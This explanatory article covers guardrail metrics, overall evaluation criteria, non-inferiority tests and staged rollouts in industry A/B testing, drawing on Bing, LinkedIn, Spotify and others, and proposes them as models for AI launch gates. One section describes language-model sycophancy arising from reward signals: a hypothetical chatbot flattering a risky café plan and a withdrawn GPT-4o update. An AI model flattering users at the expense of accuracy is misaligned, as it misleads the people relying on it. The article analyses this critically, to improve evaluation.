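# Guardrail Metrics and Overall Evaluation Criteria from A/B Testing as Templates for AI Launch Gates

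## What are overall evaluation criteria, guardrail metrics and launch gates?

An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns users to the current version of a product (the control) or a changed version (the treatment) and compares their outcomes. Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft each run more than 20,000 a year, according to *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020), a handbook by three people who worked on experimentation at those companies. Before a test starts, the company chooses an overall evaluation criterion (OEC), the metric or weighted combination of metrics that defines success. The OEC should be measurable during the experiment and predict long-term goals. The company also chooses guardrail metrics, which must not get worse by more than a stated amount, even if the OEC improves. A launch gate is any check that a product must pass before release,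 and a guardrail can serve as one. Companies that run chatbots also make a launch decision each time they replace the underlying language model.

Bing, Microsoft's search engine, tested a feature that let ads include extra links to particular parts of the advertiser's site. Revenue rose, but pages loaded more slowly and measures of user engagement fell, probably because the bigger ads took up more of the page (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023, *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*).

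Whether Bing should have launched it depends on the decision rule. Suppose a similar change raises revenue per user by 1% and page load time by 2%. A team that judges by revenue alone launches it. A team that uses a weighted sum must first decide how much lost revenue a slowdown is equivalent to. If it treats each 1% of slowdown as equal to losing 0.3% of revenue, the score is 1 − (2 × 0.3) = +0.4 and it launches the change. If it uses 0.6% instead, the score is −0.2 and it doesn't. A team with a veto on any slowdown above 1% wouldn't launch the change even if revenue rose by 10%.

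Bing's actual criterion worked as a veto. A change had to raise average revenue per user without degrading key engagement metrics. Bing eventually offset the extra space the links took up by showing fewer ads per search, and the links still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year, with a neutral effect on users. This is a good argument for vetoes in general. When gains elsewhere can't make up for harm to a guardrail metric, a team has a reason to look for a version of the change that does no damage. A weighted sum with a high enough weight on revenue would have let the original version through.

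A veto can also block changes whose benefits outweigh their harms. A breach just over the limit cancels any gain, however large, and the limit itself is somewhat arbitrary. Weights at least force a company to state how much of one metric it would trade for another. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on changes such as code migrations that should leave users' experience unchanged, proposes both approaches for different cases. It would let the single worst metric decide the launch where the metrics are non-negotiable, such as server errors, and use a weighted sum of expected losses where a governance board can set well-calibrated conversion rates. Companies also mix the two. In the recommender system that *AgentX* (2026) describes, the guardrails are nominally vetoes, but a breach sends a change to human review, and a change with a large benefit and a moderate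 breach can still proceed.

### What an A/B test measures

Companies randomise because ordinary usage data can mislead. Users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. Kohavi and colleagues attribute this to heavy users, who see more errors and also cancel less. In an experiment, software assigns users to control or treatment at random, regardless of their habits, and keeps them in the same group on later visits. Heavy users then make up nearly the same proportion of both groups, so any difference in outcomes beyond chance must come from the change being tested. The treatment effect is the average outcome in the treatment group minus the average in the control group.

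Suppose 10,000 users are in each group and the outcome is whether a user comes back the following week. In the control group 40% return, and in the treatment group 41%. The estimated effect is +1 percentage point. Another random split of the same users would have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures how much the estimate varies in this way:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.41 \times 0.59}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0069$$

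or about 0.69 points. The 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side, from roughly −0.4 to +2.4 points. Intervals built this way contain the true effect in about 95% of experiments. This one includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant.

A false positive is a significant result where no real effect exists. At the 95% level, it happens in about one comparison in twenty, and companies check their systems against that rate with A/A tests, in which both groups get the same product. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) reports that most Microsoft teams compute hundreds of metrics per experiment. If a change has no effect on 200 metrics, about ten will still show a significant difference by chance. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes a plausible case of a false positive. The company changed the format in which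 its Edge browser stores some data, which no user should have noticed, yet a key engagement metric fell with a p-value of 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one comparison in a hundred. Microsoft's analysts investigate such results by comparing the same two groups in the period before the experiment began. If the groups already differed then, the change probably didn't cause the result.

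Power is the probability that a test reaches the intended conclusion when the assumed effect is real. In the example above, if the change truly raises the return rate by one point, a test with 10,000 users per group has only about a 30% chance of finding a significant difference. Reaching 80% power, a common target, takes about 38,000 users per group. Power also differs between metrics in the same experiment. Kohavi and Longbotham mention that 100,000 users over two weeks may be enough to detect a 1% change in one metric but only a 3% change in another.

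Low power is more dangerous for a guardrail than for a metric the team hopes to improve, because the team may read a failure to detect harm as permission to launch. If the example is reversed, so that 39% return in the treatment group, the interval runs from about −2.4 to +0.4 points. Alcain and colleagues say that most experimentation platforms still treat neutral changes as safe when the interval contains zero, but these data are also compatible with a loss of more than two points. Collecting less data widens the interval and makes the guardrail easier to pass.

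A non-inferiority test fixes this by passing the metric only if the data show that it has not fallen by more than a margin set in advance. With a margin of half a point and the same 95% interval, the 39% result fails. Most harmless changes would also fail at this sample size, because a change with no effect needs about 74,000 users per group to have a 50% chance of passing.

### The jobs that metrics do

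Experimenters sort metrics by how they use them. The examples below come from *Organizational Metrics for Online Controlled Experiments* (2023), a practitioner's notes on the handbook.

| Type of metric | What the company uses it for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To state what it ultimately wants; often too slow to move within one test | Long-term revenue |
| Driver | To get an earlier and more sensitive sign of progress towards the goal | Bounce rate, session success rate |
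| Guardrail | To limit the damage a change may do elsewhere | Page load time, crash rate |
| Data-quality | To find out whether the experiment ran correctly | Ratio of users between groups, data loss rate |

The OEC has to connect goal and driver metrics. Kohavi and colleagues define it as a quantitative measure of the experiment's objective that can be measured during the experiment and is believed to causally drive long-term aims. Profit fails the second condition because a company can raise it for a few weeks by raising prices and lose customers later. Industrial engineers used the idea earlier, and Kohavi and colleagues cite Ranjit Roy's 2001 book on the design of experiments for the advice to combine several objectives into one number, possibly a weighted one. For a search engine, that number might combine sessions per user, the share of sessions in which the user finds something, and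 advertising revenue.

Weights inside the OEC can therefore also protect users without a separate guardrail. In 2012 a Bing developer tested a longer title line for ads, and revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Kohavi and colleagues count the change as a success only because key user-experience metrics did not fall significantly. They point out that revenue alone would be a poor OEC, since a company could raise it by filling the site with ads.

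One reason to have guardrails as well as a success metric is timing. According to Spotify's glossary, the harm from a feature that makes an app 200 milliseconds slower doesn't appear in the success metric until users start to leave. By then the test may be over. *Introduction and Motivation*, the handbook's first chapter, cites an Amazon experiment in which a deliberate delay of 100 milliseconds cut sales by 1%. Another reason is that one part of a product can grow at the expense of another. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), which sets out Spotify's approach, gives the example of a test meant to increase minutes of music played, with minutes of podcasts as the guardrail.

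Guardrails of this sort protect the organisation and its users. They nearly always have a tolerance, because almost any new feature adds a little to what a page has to load. Dmitriev and colleagues write that teams at Microsoft expect small degradations in page load time but generally do not allow large ones.

Other guardrails protect the experiment from its own errors. *Sample Ratio Mismatch and Other Trust-Related Guardrail Metrics* (2020), a later chapter of the handbook, calls these "trust-related" and those that protect the business "organizational". (Dmitriev and colleagues classify the trust-related ones under data quality, so the same check appears under two names.) The standard example is sample ratio mismatch, where the split of users between the groups differs from the planned one by more than chance allows. Say a company plans an even split of 100,000 users and finds 50,600 in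 control and 49,400 in treatment. A working randomiser would produce a gap that wide less than twice in ten thousand experiments, so something has gone wrong. Perhaps the new version crashes on old phones before it can log a visit, in which case the least satisfied users are missing from the treatment group and its averages look better than they should. About 6% of experiments at Microsoft showed such a mismatch.

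When a trust-related guardrail fails, the team has no reliable result to weigh in a trade-off, so it fixes the experiment and runs it again. When an organisational guardrail is breached, the result may still be sound, and the dispute is over how much it is worth. Practitioners call such a breach launch-blocking if it is enough by itself to stop the release.

Companies also limit how many people a bad change can reach while they are still measuring it. In a staged rollout, they release a change to growing shares of users, with checks at each step. Microsoft may start with 1% of traffic, then go to 5% and 10%. The early steps have little statistical power, so they can catch only large failures. Subtler harm becomes detectable as more users receive the change.

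### How a language-model update differs from a new feature

A chatbot's manner of answering comes mostly from the parameters of a language model, the enormous set of numbers that training adjusts, and much less from code that engineers write for each feature. In May 2025, OpenAI described how it updates the models in ChatGPT. It starts with a base model that has already learned to predict text, then trains it on ideal responses written by people or by existing models, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, the company scores the answers using reward signals from a variety of sources, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model therefore tends to do more of whatever the signals reward, even if the company didn't intend to reward it.

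Bing's extra links changed the ads on a results page, and engineers could remove them without touching anything else. Changes to a language model are harder to isolate because much the same parameters produce its replies about a tax form, a divorce and a programming error. A reward that slightly favours warm answers in one kind of conversation can therefore change the tone of all of them. OpenAI also often tests many minor adjustments to the training process independently, then combines them into a single updated model and evaluates that for launch. Adjustments that looked harmless separately may cause harm together. An A/B test of the old model against the new one is still a valid comparison, but it doesn't show which adjustment caused a difference or which conversations to check for it.

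One of the behaviours that can spread this way is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. If a user writes that she is about to put her savings into a café that sells only cold soup, a sycophantic reply praises her courage and originality and urges her to trust her instincts. A useful reply might praise the idea too, but it would also ask about winter sales and suggest trying a market stall before she signs a lease. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, contained the instruction "don't be sycophantic", as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes. OpenAI still had to withdraw a sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

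A/B testing has faced a somewhat similar problem. PostHog's *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained* describes a test in which Airbnb stopped showing guests the house rules at checkout. Bookings rose, but review ratings, one of the guardrails, fell. Guests preferred the smoother checkout but were less happy with the outcome. Airbnb could detect this because guests found out during their stay what they had missed and could complain in a review. The café owner may need a year to find out, and she may never connect her losses with the chatbot. Meanwhile, she may rate the flattering reply highly and keep using the chatbot, which counts in the update's favour on most success metrics. This raises the question of whether a system built to protect page speed and revenue can also protect users from a behaviour they like.

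## How do companies choose the metric that counts as success?

In a Bing experiment, a bug gave the treatment group very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Kohavi and colleagues, who described the case in 2012, explain that people had to search again when the first results were useless, and clicked on more ads because the ads looked more relevant by comparison. Bing's top executives wanted a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, and many projects had incentives to increase both, so the bug counted as a great success by those measures.

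Nobody would have launched it deliberately, but a change that made the results only slightly worse might have raised both numbers by 1%, and a team with those incentives could easily have mistaken that change for an improvement. Bing needed a success metric that would fall when search results got worse.

Bing's share of searches is the number of distinct queries on Bing in a month divided by the number on all search engines. Kohavi and colleagues took the top half of that fraction, which Bing can measure, and split it into three factors: the number of users, the sessions per user and the queries per session. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The design of an experiment fixes the number of users in each group, which leaves:

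$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{user}} = \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}$$

The figures below are invented, but they produce a rise in queries of about the size Bing saw.

| Metric | Control | Treatment with the bug | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per session | 2.0 | 2.24 | +12% |
| Sessions per user | 10 | 9.82 | −1.8% |
| Queries per user | 20 | 22 | +10% |

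In this example, users make more queries only because they need more attempts in each session. They also come back slightly less often, which is bad for Bing in the long run, but the total number of queries doesn't show this.

Queries per session should usually fall as a search engine improves, because users find answers in fewer attempts. But it is a risky success metric because it also falls when users give up. Kohavi and colleagues concluded that the goal should be to increase sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. Sessions per user became a key component of Bing's OEC.

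This assumes that people return to a search engine because it helped them. That's plausible when they can easily switch to a competitor, and much longer experiments on search and advertising quality can test it. The assumption is less obviously true of a chatbot, which people may also revisit because it flatters them.

### Sensitivity and directionality

An OEC also has to move within the roughly two weeks that a test lasts. Shi (2016), in *Data-Driven Metric Development for Online Controlled Experiments*, a talk on a paper written with Alex Deng, calls directionality and sensitivity the two fundamental qualities of an OEC. According to the tutorial *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018), a metric has directionality if the sign of its change matches the effect on users, and it is sensitive if an experiment can detect a significant difference when there is a real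 effect. Queries per user responded strongly to the bug at Bing, but in the wrong direction.

Microsoft Research's *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric* (2022) expresses a metric's sensitivity as the probability that a change affects the metric, multiplied by the statistical power to detect that effect. If one change in five affects the metric and the power is 80%, a team will detect a real effect in 16% of its experiments. Adding users raises only the power, so a bigger experiment won't help much if hardly any of the team's changes affect the metric.

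A metric's sensitivity also depends on what a team is testing. Dmitriev and Wu (2016) point out in *Measuring Metrics* that page load time may be very sensitive when a team adds visual features to a page, but insensitive when it replaces a ranking algorithm with one that takes roughly as long to run. So a company has to measure sensitivity on the kinds of experiments it runs.

Sessions per user is hard to move and noisy. Dmitriev and Wu assume that a person's need for web search is roughly constant, so more sessions on Bing would mean fewer on a rival. Few users change their habits that much in two weeks. The metric is also a raw count, and a small number of very active users make counts noisy. Dmitriev and colleagues note that for many count metrics, running the experiment longer doesn't shrink the confidence interval.

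If the standard deviation of sessions per user equals the mean, detecting the 1.8% fall in the table with 80% power takes about 48,000 users per group. Detecting a 0.2% improvement takes 81 times as many, or about 3.9 million, because the number of users required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A team making small improvements to search will almost never detect them with this metric.

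Other companies have the same trouble with their main long-term measure, which they often call a North Star metric. Many experiments fail to move this metric, and *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) attributes this partly to the metric's low sensitivity.

Analysts can make a metric less noisy by bounding it. The share of queries that lead to a click must lie between 0 and 1, so a few hyperactive users can't distort it much. Dmitriev and Wu found it far more sensitive than the number of queries with clicks per user. They also cite an earlier result that capping revenue at $10 per user let Bing detect changes 30% smaller with the same number of users. But a bounded metric can still improve when the product gets worse, and a power calculation can't detect that problem.

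### Testing metrics against past experiments

To check directionality, a company needs experiments whose value it already knows. Dmitriev and Wu describe a collection of over 100 such experiments at Bing, each labeled positive or negative according to whether the change made Bing better for its users.

A panel of Bing analysts reviewed each experiment with its owner to label it good or bad, using user studies and feedback as well as metrics. Labels based only on the existing metrics would have favoured the metrics that Bing was trying to improve on. Bing also couldn't rely on launch decisions for the labels, because it ran many experiments only to learn about user behaviour, some rejected changes were early versions of good ideas, and some launched changes were infrastructure work that users never noticed.

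The collection deliberately included cases where the current metrics failed. If someone searches for the time in Rome and Bing displays it at the top of the page, she has no reason to click on anything. A metric that counts a long visit to a result as success would record this search as a failure.

Bing scored each candidate metric by its label agreement:

$$\text{label agreement} = \frac{\max(N_{+},\,N_{-})}{N}$$

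Here *N* is the number of labelled experiments, *N*₊ is the number in which the metric moved significantly in the direction of the label, and *N*₋ is the number in which it moved significantly in the opposite direction. Taking the larger of *N*₊ and *N*₋ determines from the data whether the metric should rise or fall.

Of the common metrics that Dmitriev and Wu compared, sessions per user scored lowest and click rates scored highest, particularly the click rate on ordinary web results. Bing had even better metrics, based on a proprietary definition of a successful search. Page speed and similar system metrics were sensitive but agreed poorly with the labels. Queries per user, queries per session and the click rate on ads agreed better with the labels when a fall was counted as an improvement, which supported, over many experiments, what Bing had learned from one bug.

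Small differences in definition sometimes mattered a lot. Bing compared the time until a user's first click with the time until the first "long" click, after which the user stays away from the search page for at least 30 seconds. Requiring a long click nearly doubled sensitivity and tripled label agreement. When the two versions moved significantly in opposite directions, the long-click version was right. But changing the threshold to 15 or 60 seconds made little difference to the metrics Bing tested.

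Bing had good reasons for choosing sessions per user, but it came last because label agreement rewards a metric for moving often. Imagine 100 labelled experiments. Sessions per user moves significantly in five and matches the label every time, so it scores 0.05. A click rate moves in 40, matches the label in 34 and contradicts it in six, so it scores 0.34. The click rate ranks higher, although it is wrong in 15% of the cases where it moves. Dmitriev and Wu also tried a version of the score that subtracts disagreements, but they mostly ignored disagreements because these usually had known causes and showed up in other metrics. That's reasonable for a company with hundreds of other metrics and people who look at them, but a score that ignores disagreements would be a poor basis for automating the launch decision.

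Microsoft Research later treated sessions per user as a guardrail rather than a success metric, because in a well-optimised product it is very difficult to improve in a short test but can easily get worse. With the invented figures above, an ordinary experiment could detect a bug that reduced sessions by 1.8%, but would be unlikely to detect a gain of 0.2%. A loss of 0.2% would be just as hard to detect, so the guardrail protects mainly against serious damage.

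The labels have limits too. Dmitriev and Wu call the hand-picked collection inherently biased and encourage analysts to repeat their tests on a random sample of recent experiments. That sample has no labels, so analysts can use it to confirm sensitivity but not directionality. If a change harms people in a way that neither those people nor the panel notice, the label will be wrong and the company will select metrics that miss the same harm.

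LinkedIn got its labels by asking users. By 2017, its members had endorsed one another's skills over 10 billion times. That total looks excellent if the goal is volume, but many endorsements came from people who knew little about the skill. *Data + Intuition* (Chen and Fu, 2017) explains that LinkedIn had no good way to pick out the valuable endorsements from users' behaviour, because users complained about worthless ones but very rarely hid them from their profiles.

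LinkedIn surveyed endorsement recipients in its app and collected 30,563 responses in 18 days. It asked them how familiar the endorser was with their skill and whether the endorsement improved their reputation. Chen and Fu used machine learning to cut 84 possible predictors of a good endorsement to 12, and built over 30 simple definitions from those 12. They gave the product team the best three, with figures for their accuracy, and the team picked one. The question about familiarity seems especially well chosen, because a recipient can be pleased with an endorsement and still admit that the endorser has never seen her work.

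### Weights, constraints and separate roles

A company that combines several metrics into one OEC has to choose the weights. Suppose Bing had scored changes by adding 0.7 times the percentage change in sessions per user to 0.3 times the percentage change in revenue per user. With the invented 1.8% fall in sessions and the real 30% rise in revenue, the bug scores

$$0.7 \times (-1.8) + 0.3 \times 30 \approx +7.7$$

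and Bing launches it. Giving sessions more than twice the weight of revenue sounds cautious, but revenue moves much more easily. Kohavi (2013), in *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing*, writes that experiments quite often shift revenue by 1% without anyone intending it.

To reject the bug, Bing would have to put over 94% of the weight on sessions, which would make a 1% change in sessions count as much as a change of about 17% in revenue. Every team would then have to use that rate, so a team whose change raised revenue by 5% but lowered sessions by 0.4% would have to abandon it, even if its managers thought the trade was good. A weighted sum also treats a 10% loss of sessions as ten times as bad as a 1% loss, although the larger loss might threaten the whole business.

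These weights also create a statistical problem. In the experiment with 48,000 users per group, the standard error on sessions per user is about 0.64%, equivalent to almost 11% of revenue at the new rate. Bing would have corrected the OEC's direction but made the metric too noisy to detect a real 1% gain in revenue.

Kohavi and colleagues recommend customer lifetime value, the total a customer is worth to the company over the years, as the guiding principle for an OEC. In theory, the weight on each metric would reflect how much a change in it adds to that value, but this requires a good estimate of, for example, what an extra visit today is worth years from now.

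A company can also fit the weights to past experiments. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) did this in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, using about 300 experiments on a large recommendation system at Google, where the long-term goal was daily active users. Across 70 candidate metrics, the more sensitive ones tended to correlate less with that goal. Zito and colleagues therefore searched for weighted averages of metrics that were both sensitive and correlated with the goal. They discarded any set of weights if another was better on one criterion and at least as good on the other, then chose among the rest on statistical and product grounds.

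They then tested the chosen combination on over 500 later experiments. It moved significantly 8.5 times as often as the short-term figure for daily active users. When the long-term figure moved significantly, the combination also moved significantly in 72% of cases, compared with about 40% for the short-term figure. The combination never moved significantly in the opposite direction to the long-term figure in these experiments, and did so in under 1% of cases in other analyses. Google refits the weights every five or six months because the relationship between the metrics may change.

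This is good evidence that a company can predict its chosen goal from signals it can measure sooner. But "long-term" here means the last week of a 30-day experiment, and the goal is itself a measure of use. If a change makes people open an app more often but leaves them worse off, weights fitted this way will count it as an improvement, whereas Bing's panel had to judge whether users were better off.

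Bing's rule for advertising is to raise revenue per user without degrading engagement, which is a compromise between a weighted OEC and a set of separate metrics. Bing doesn't have to decide how much revenue a lost session is worth, and the noise in sessions doesn't make the revenue estimate less precise. But a test with low power can still miss harm. With only 10,000 users per group, a 1.8% fall in sessions would usually not be statistically significant.

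Spotify's statisticians go further and give every metric an explicit role. Their paper *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* argues that a good OEC takes long research and strong agreement within the organisation, and that one OEC may not suit a large company with diverse businesses. Experimenters may also struggle to understand a result from a complicated formula. An OEC usually leaves out checks on the experiment's validity and many of the metrics that shouldn't get worse, so the company still needs other rules.

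Spotify's *What is Multi-Metric Decision Making?* gives the example of a recommendation algorithm that increases streams per session but reduces the variety of artists people hear, which may make them less satisfied over time. To combine the two in a weighted OEC, a team would have to decide how many streams a given loss of variety is worth. It could instead make streams the success metric and variety a guardrail with its own margin. Spotify also tests every success metric and guardrail for deterioration, so a team can detect a real loss even when it is too small to breach the guardrail's margin.

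I find this more transparent than a weighted sum, but it doesn't remove the need for judgement.

Someone still has to set each margin and choose the success metrics. According to Spotify's *Experimentation RFP*, a guide to choosing a testing platform, the median experiment at the company has two user-defined success metrics. A team free to choose may pick a metric that is easy to move, such as clicks on its own feature. Dmitriev and Wu warn that such clicks often come at the expense of other parts of the page, so the team can report a success while overall use stays the same.

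### Two misreadings that can reverse a launch decision

Even a well-chosen metric can mislead a team that doesn't look at how it changed. Dmitriev and colleagues describe an experiment in which Microsoft moved a block of links on the MSN.com home page up from near the bottom. The block's click-through rate, which is clicks divided by the number of times users saw the block, fell by 40%. A team using that rate as its success metric would have cancelled the change.

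Clicks on the block rose by 74%, but the number of times users saw it rose by 200% because they no longer had to scroll so far. Its click-through rate therefore fell by 42% (1.74 / 3.00 = 0.58). The click-through rate of the whole page stayed flat, and revenue rose because the promoted block earned more per click than the blocks that lost clicks. Microsoft judged the result to be good. Bounded ratios make metrics more sensitive, but a ratio can fall because its denominator grew. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend always showing the numerator and denominator beside it.

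The other mistake is to accept a surprising result because it is welcome. In another MSN.com experiment, Microsoft replaced a button that opened the Outlook.com website with one that opened the mail app on the user's computer. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on the adjacent button by 27%, and navigation clicks across the whole page by 4.7%.

But measures of retention and satisfaction hadn't moved significantly, and clicks on the new button were falling quickly from day to day. Dmitriev and colleagues believe users were confused. Some kept clicking, hoping the button would work as before, and some may have tried its neighbour to see whether other buttons still worked. Microsoft stopped the experiment early. In a Windows Store test, views of one type of page rose by 10% because the pages were blank and people kept trying to open them.

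Dmitriev and colleagues connect these cases to Twyman's law, the saying that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. People tend to investigate a surprising loss and celebrate a surprising gain, although a bug can cause either. Microsoft therefore set up automatic alerts and shutdowns for unexpectedly large movements, so that a sudden 30% rise or fall in revenue can stop an experiment.

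## How does a guardrail metric stop a launch in practice?

Suppose a team at a travel site wants to show larger photos in its search results. It expects more bookings, but the photos will slow the pages down. The change has to pass several checks between the first design and the full launch. Software runs some of these checks and can stop an experiment within a second, while others only start a discussion among managers.

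### Who chooses the guardrails

The team picks its own success metric, but it usually can't pick all of its guardrails. Microsoft advises product teams to compute a core set of metrics for every experiment, so a team focused on a photo feature will still see a rise in crashes. Rydberg (2026) reports in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* that Spotify requires every experiment on its platform to have global guardrails, such as app stability and core engagement, and local ones for the part of the app that the team is changing.

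At LinkedIn, each metric has owners who decide how much harm to it the company will accept. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) say in *SQR* that owners usually cap how much any experiment may hurt the metric's overall health in a day. The owners of the page speed metric therefore set its limit, and a team with a slow feature can't choose a more generous one. Site reliability engineers and other stakeholders also approve the plan before an automated rollout begins.

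At Booking.com, anyone could create a metric and have it computed for every experiment if it mattered to the whole business, according to *Democratizing online controlled experiments at Booking.com* (Lopez Kaufman, Pitchforth and Vermeer, 2017). But teams had to pre-register their experiments by stating which customer behaviour they wanted to change, which metrics would show the change and how they expected those metrics to move. Everyone could also look up any past experiment and see its hypothesis, the final decision and the same data its owners saw.

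Pre-registration and open results make it harder to redefine success afterwards. If the photographs increase clicks but not bookings, colleagues can see that the team never predicted more clicks. Similarly, Rydberg argues that a team that waits for guardrail results before deciding what counts as a regression will find a way to explain every regression away.

### Automatic stops in the first minutes

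In 2017, Booking.com could trace the effect of any experiment on the business within a minute, and it encouraged all staff to stop harmful experiments, even those run by other teams. The company could easily have automated these stops but chose not to. Lopez Kaufman and colleagues argued that automation would weaken teams' responsibility for their own experiments. They also pointed out that some experiments are run to learn about visitors rather than to improve a metric, so deciding whether one does more harm than good takes judgement.

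By 2019, Booking.com had made an exception. *How we use online controlled experiments at Booking.com to release new features* (Iskra and Vermeer, 2019) describes a "circuit breaker" that monitors every new feature for its first three minutes and shuts it off if it causes severe errors. In one case, a feature caused errors for 47% of the users who reached the new code, and the circuit breaker stopped it within a second.

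The circuit breaker tests for harm about four times per second, or roughly 720 times in three minutes, with no correction for repeated testing. At the usual 5% significance level, it would stop many harmless features by chance. Booking.com uses a much stricter threshold, so only very large failures trigger the breaker. By 2019 it had wrongly stopped one experiment, which the team restarted. After three minutes, the team is responsible for monitoring again.

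Booking.com automated this stop because it couldn't imagine a case in which more error pages would be acceptable. The circuit breaker therefore catches only a narrow category of harm. It would react if the larger photographs broke the booking button, but not if they made the page load a little more slowly. It would also miss a flattering reply from a chatbot, because the reply doesn't produce an error page.

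Airbnb's automatic stop covers a longer period. Its Safe Deploys system, described in *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production* by Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, increases an experiment's exposure in stages over the first 24 hours. It shuts the experiment down if a metric falls by more than 20% with an adjusted p-value of 0.01 or less. A 15% fall in bookings would seriously hurt Airbnb but still pass this check, so the company needs other guardrails for declines of 20% or less.

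Microsoft relies more on alerts, which it ranks from P0 (a catastrophic failure) to P2 (a possible problem) (Microsoft, 2021). The experiment's owner decides how to respond, but for some experiments an alert can trigger an automatic shutdown in case the owner doesn't react in time. In one Bing experiment, a bug led to a "404" (page not found) error, and Microsoft credits an automatic shutdown with limiting the damage.

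These alerts go out only when there is strong evidence of harm. Bing has one for a fall of 5% or more in the page click rate. If the rate has fallen by an estimated 7% with a standard error of 1.5 points, the true fall could easily be under 5%, so no alert goes out. If the standard error is 0.5 points, the alert goes out. A non-inferiority test with a 5% margin would fail the change in both cases, because it requires evidence that the fall is smaller than 5%. Alerts are sensible for deciding which running experiments to interrupt, but they can't replace a non-inferiority test before a launch.

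Companies that buy their testing software can often choose between the two responses. Optimizely's *Guardrail alerts* documentation describes an automatic pause that can be turned on for each guardrail but is off by default. The software checks every six hours in the first two weeks, so a breach could last nearly that long even with the pause on.

### Staged rollout

A change that survives its first day still reaches only some users. In 2018, LinkedIn was running over 5,000 experiments a year, and the average experiment went through four stages of about six days each before it reached everyone. Teams chose their own stages, and in 2015 they used more than 300 different sequences. They also waited about as long at 5% of traffic as at 50%, often hoping that a result would become significant.

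Xu and colleagues show that this kind of caution can lose more revenue than it saves. Suppose a change cuts revenue by 1%. Running the test on 10% of traffic for two weeks exposes the equivalent of 1.4 full days of traffic to the loss (14 × 0.10), and the test is still too small to detect it. Running it on 50% for two days exposes the equivalent of only one full day (2 × 0.50), and at LinkedIn that test was large enough to detect the loss.

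A test with one treatment is most precise when half of the users are in each group. With a fixed number of users, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{q(1-q)}$$

where *q* is the share of users in the treatment group. This equals 4 at 50% and about 21 at 5%, so the confidence interval is about 2.3 times as wide at 5%.

LinkedIn therefore divided its rollouts into phases. The early stages, below 50%, exist only to limit damage, and teams should leave them as soon as the risk looks small. The experiment then stays at 50% for at least a week to measure the effect. A team may then spend a day or so at a higher share to check that the servers can handle the load. If it expects the effect to change over time, it may also keep a small group of users, perhaps 5%, on the old version for a month or more.

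In the early stages, software calculates the risk of moving to a share *q* of traffic for each important metric:

$$R(q) = |\delta| \times g(r) \times h(q)$$

Here δ is the relative change in the metric among affected users, and *r* is the share of traffic that the change affects. The functions *g* and *h* return *r* and *q*, or a fixed minimum when these are very small. Without the minimum, a disastrous change would count as safe if it reached few enough people.

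Suppose the photographs appear to 20% of users and reduce those users' bookings by 4%, and the owners of the bookings metric will accept a loss of up to 0.25%. At 25% of traffic, the risk is 4% × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.2%, so the rollout can continue. At 50%, the risk would be 0.4%, so the rollout can't go that far.

The formula uses the absolute value of δ, so a large improvement also counts as a risk. Xu and colleagues had seen many apparent improvements turn out to be bad, as happened with the Bing bug that increased searches and revenue.

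The true value of δ is unknown, so the software repeats the calculation daily with a sequential test, which allows repeated looks at the data. LinkedIn accepts up to a 20% chance of moving a change forward when the risk is too high, but only a 1% chance of holding back a safe one. If the test is still undecided after seven days, the software recommends moving forward. This rule is acceptable here because the more precise stage at 50% follows and LinkedIn says it can identify bad experiments quickly, but it would be a poor rule for a final launch.

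The rules are stricter at 50%. If one of the few metrics that matter most to the experiment has fallen significantly, the software stops recommending a launch and the team has to look more closely. Blocking a launch over any of the other metrics, often more than 100, takes much stronger evidence, because some of them will fall by chance.

Spotify separates testing an idea from releasing it. Ankargren explains in *Experiment like Spotify* that the A/B test runs on a fixed share of users and tracks both success metrics and guardrails. If the team decides to release the change, it starts a rollout and can raise or lower the share of users at any time. The rollout tracks only guardrails, because the team already has evidence of benefit and now needs to check, for example, that the servers can handle the change. Spotify says rollouts have been easier to introduce than A/B tests, because almost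 everyone understands the value of releasing changes safely.

Microsoft sometimes tries a change first on its own employees or beta users. A change that does serious damage in these groups will probably also do serious damage among other users, but Microsoft warns against assuming that other results will carry over to the general public.

### Guardrails on the experiment itself

All of these checks assume that the experiment is measuring what it should. Larger photographs are a good example of how that can fail. Imagine that 100,000 users are in each group and that 10% of them have slow connections. In the control group, pages take 8 seconds to load for users with slow connections and 2 seconds for everyone else, an average of 2.6 seconds. The photographs add 0.2 seconds for everybody, and half of the users with slow connections give up before the site records their visit. The average for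 the remaining 95,000 users is

$$\frac{90{,}000 \times 2.2 + 5{,}000 \times 8.2}{95{,}000} \approx 2.5 \text{ seconds}$$

The pages appear to have become faster, although they are slower for every single user. The page-speed guardrail would pass.

A check for sample ratio mismatch catches this. The site recorded 195,000 users, so an even split would put 97,500 in each group. The usual method is a chi-squared test, which squares each group's difference from the expected number, divides by that number and adds the results:

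$$\chi^2 = \frac{(100{,}000 - 97{,}500)^2}{97{,}500} + \frac{(95{,}000 - 97{,}500)^2}{97{,}500} \approx 128$$

A working experiment would produce a value above 10.8 only about once in a thousand times, so 128 is overwhelming evidence of a fault.

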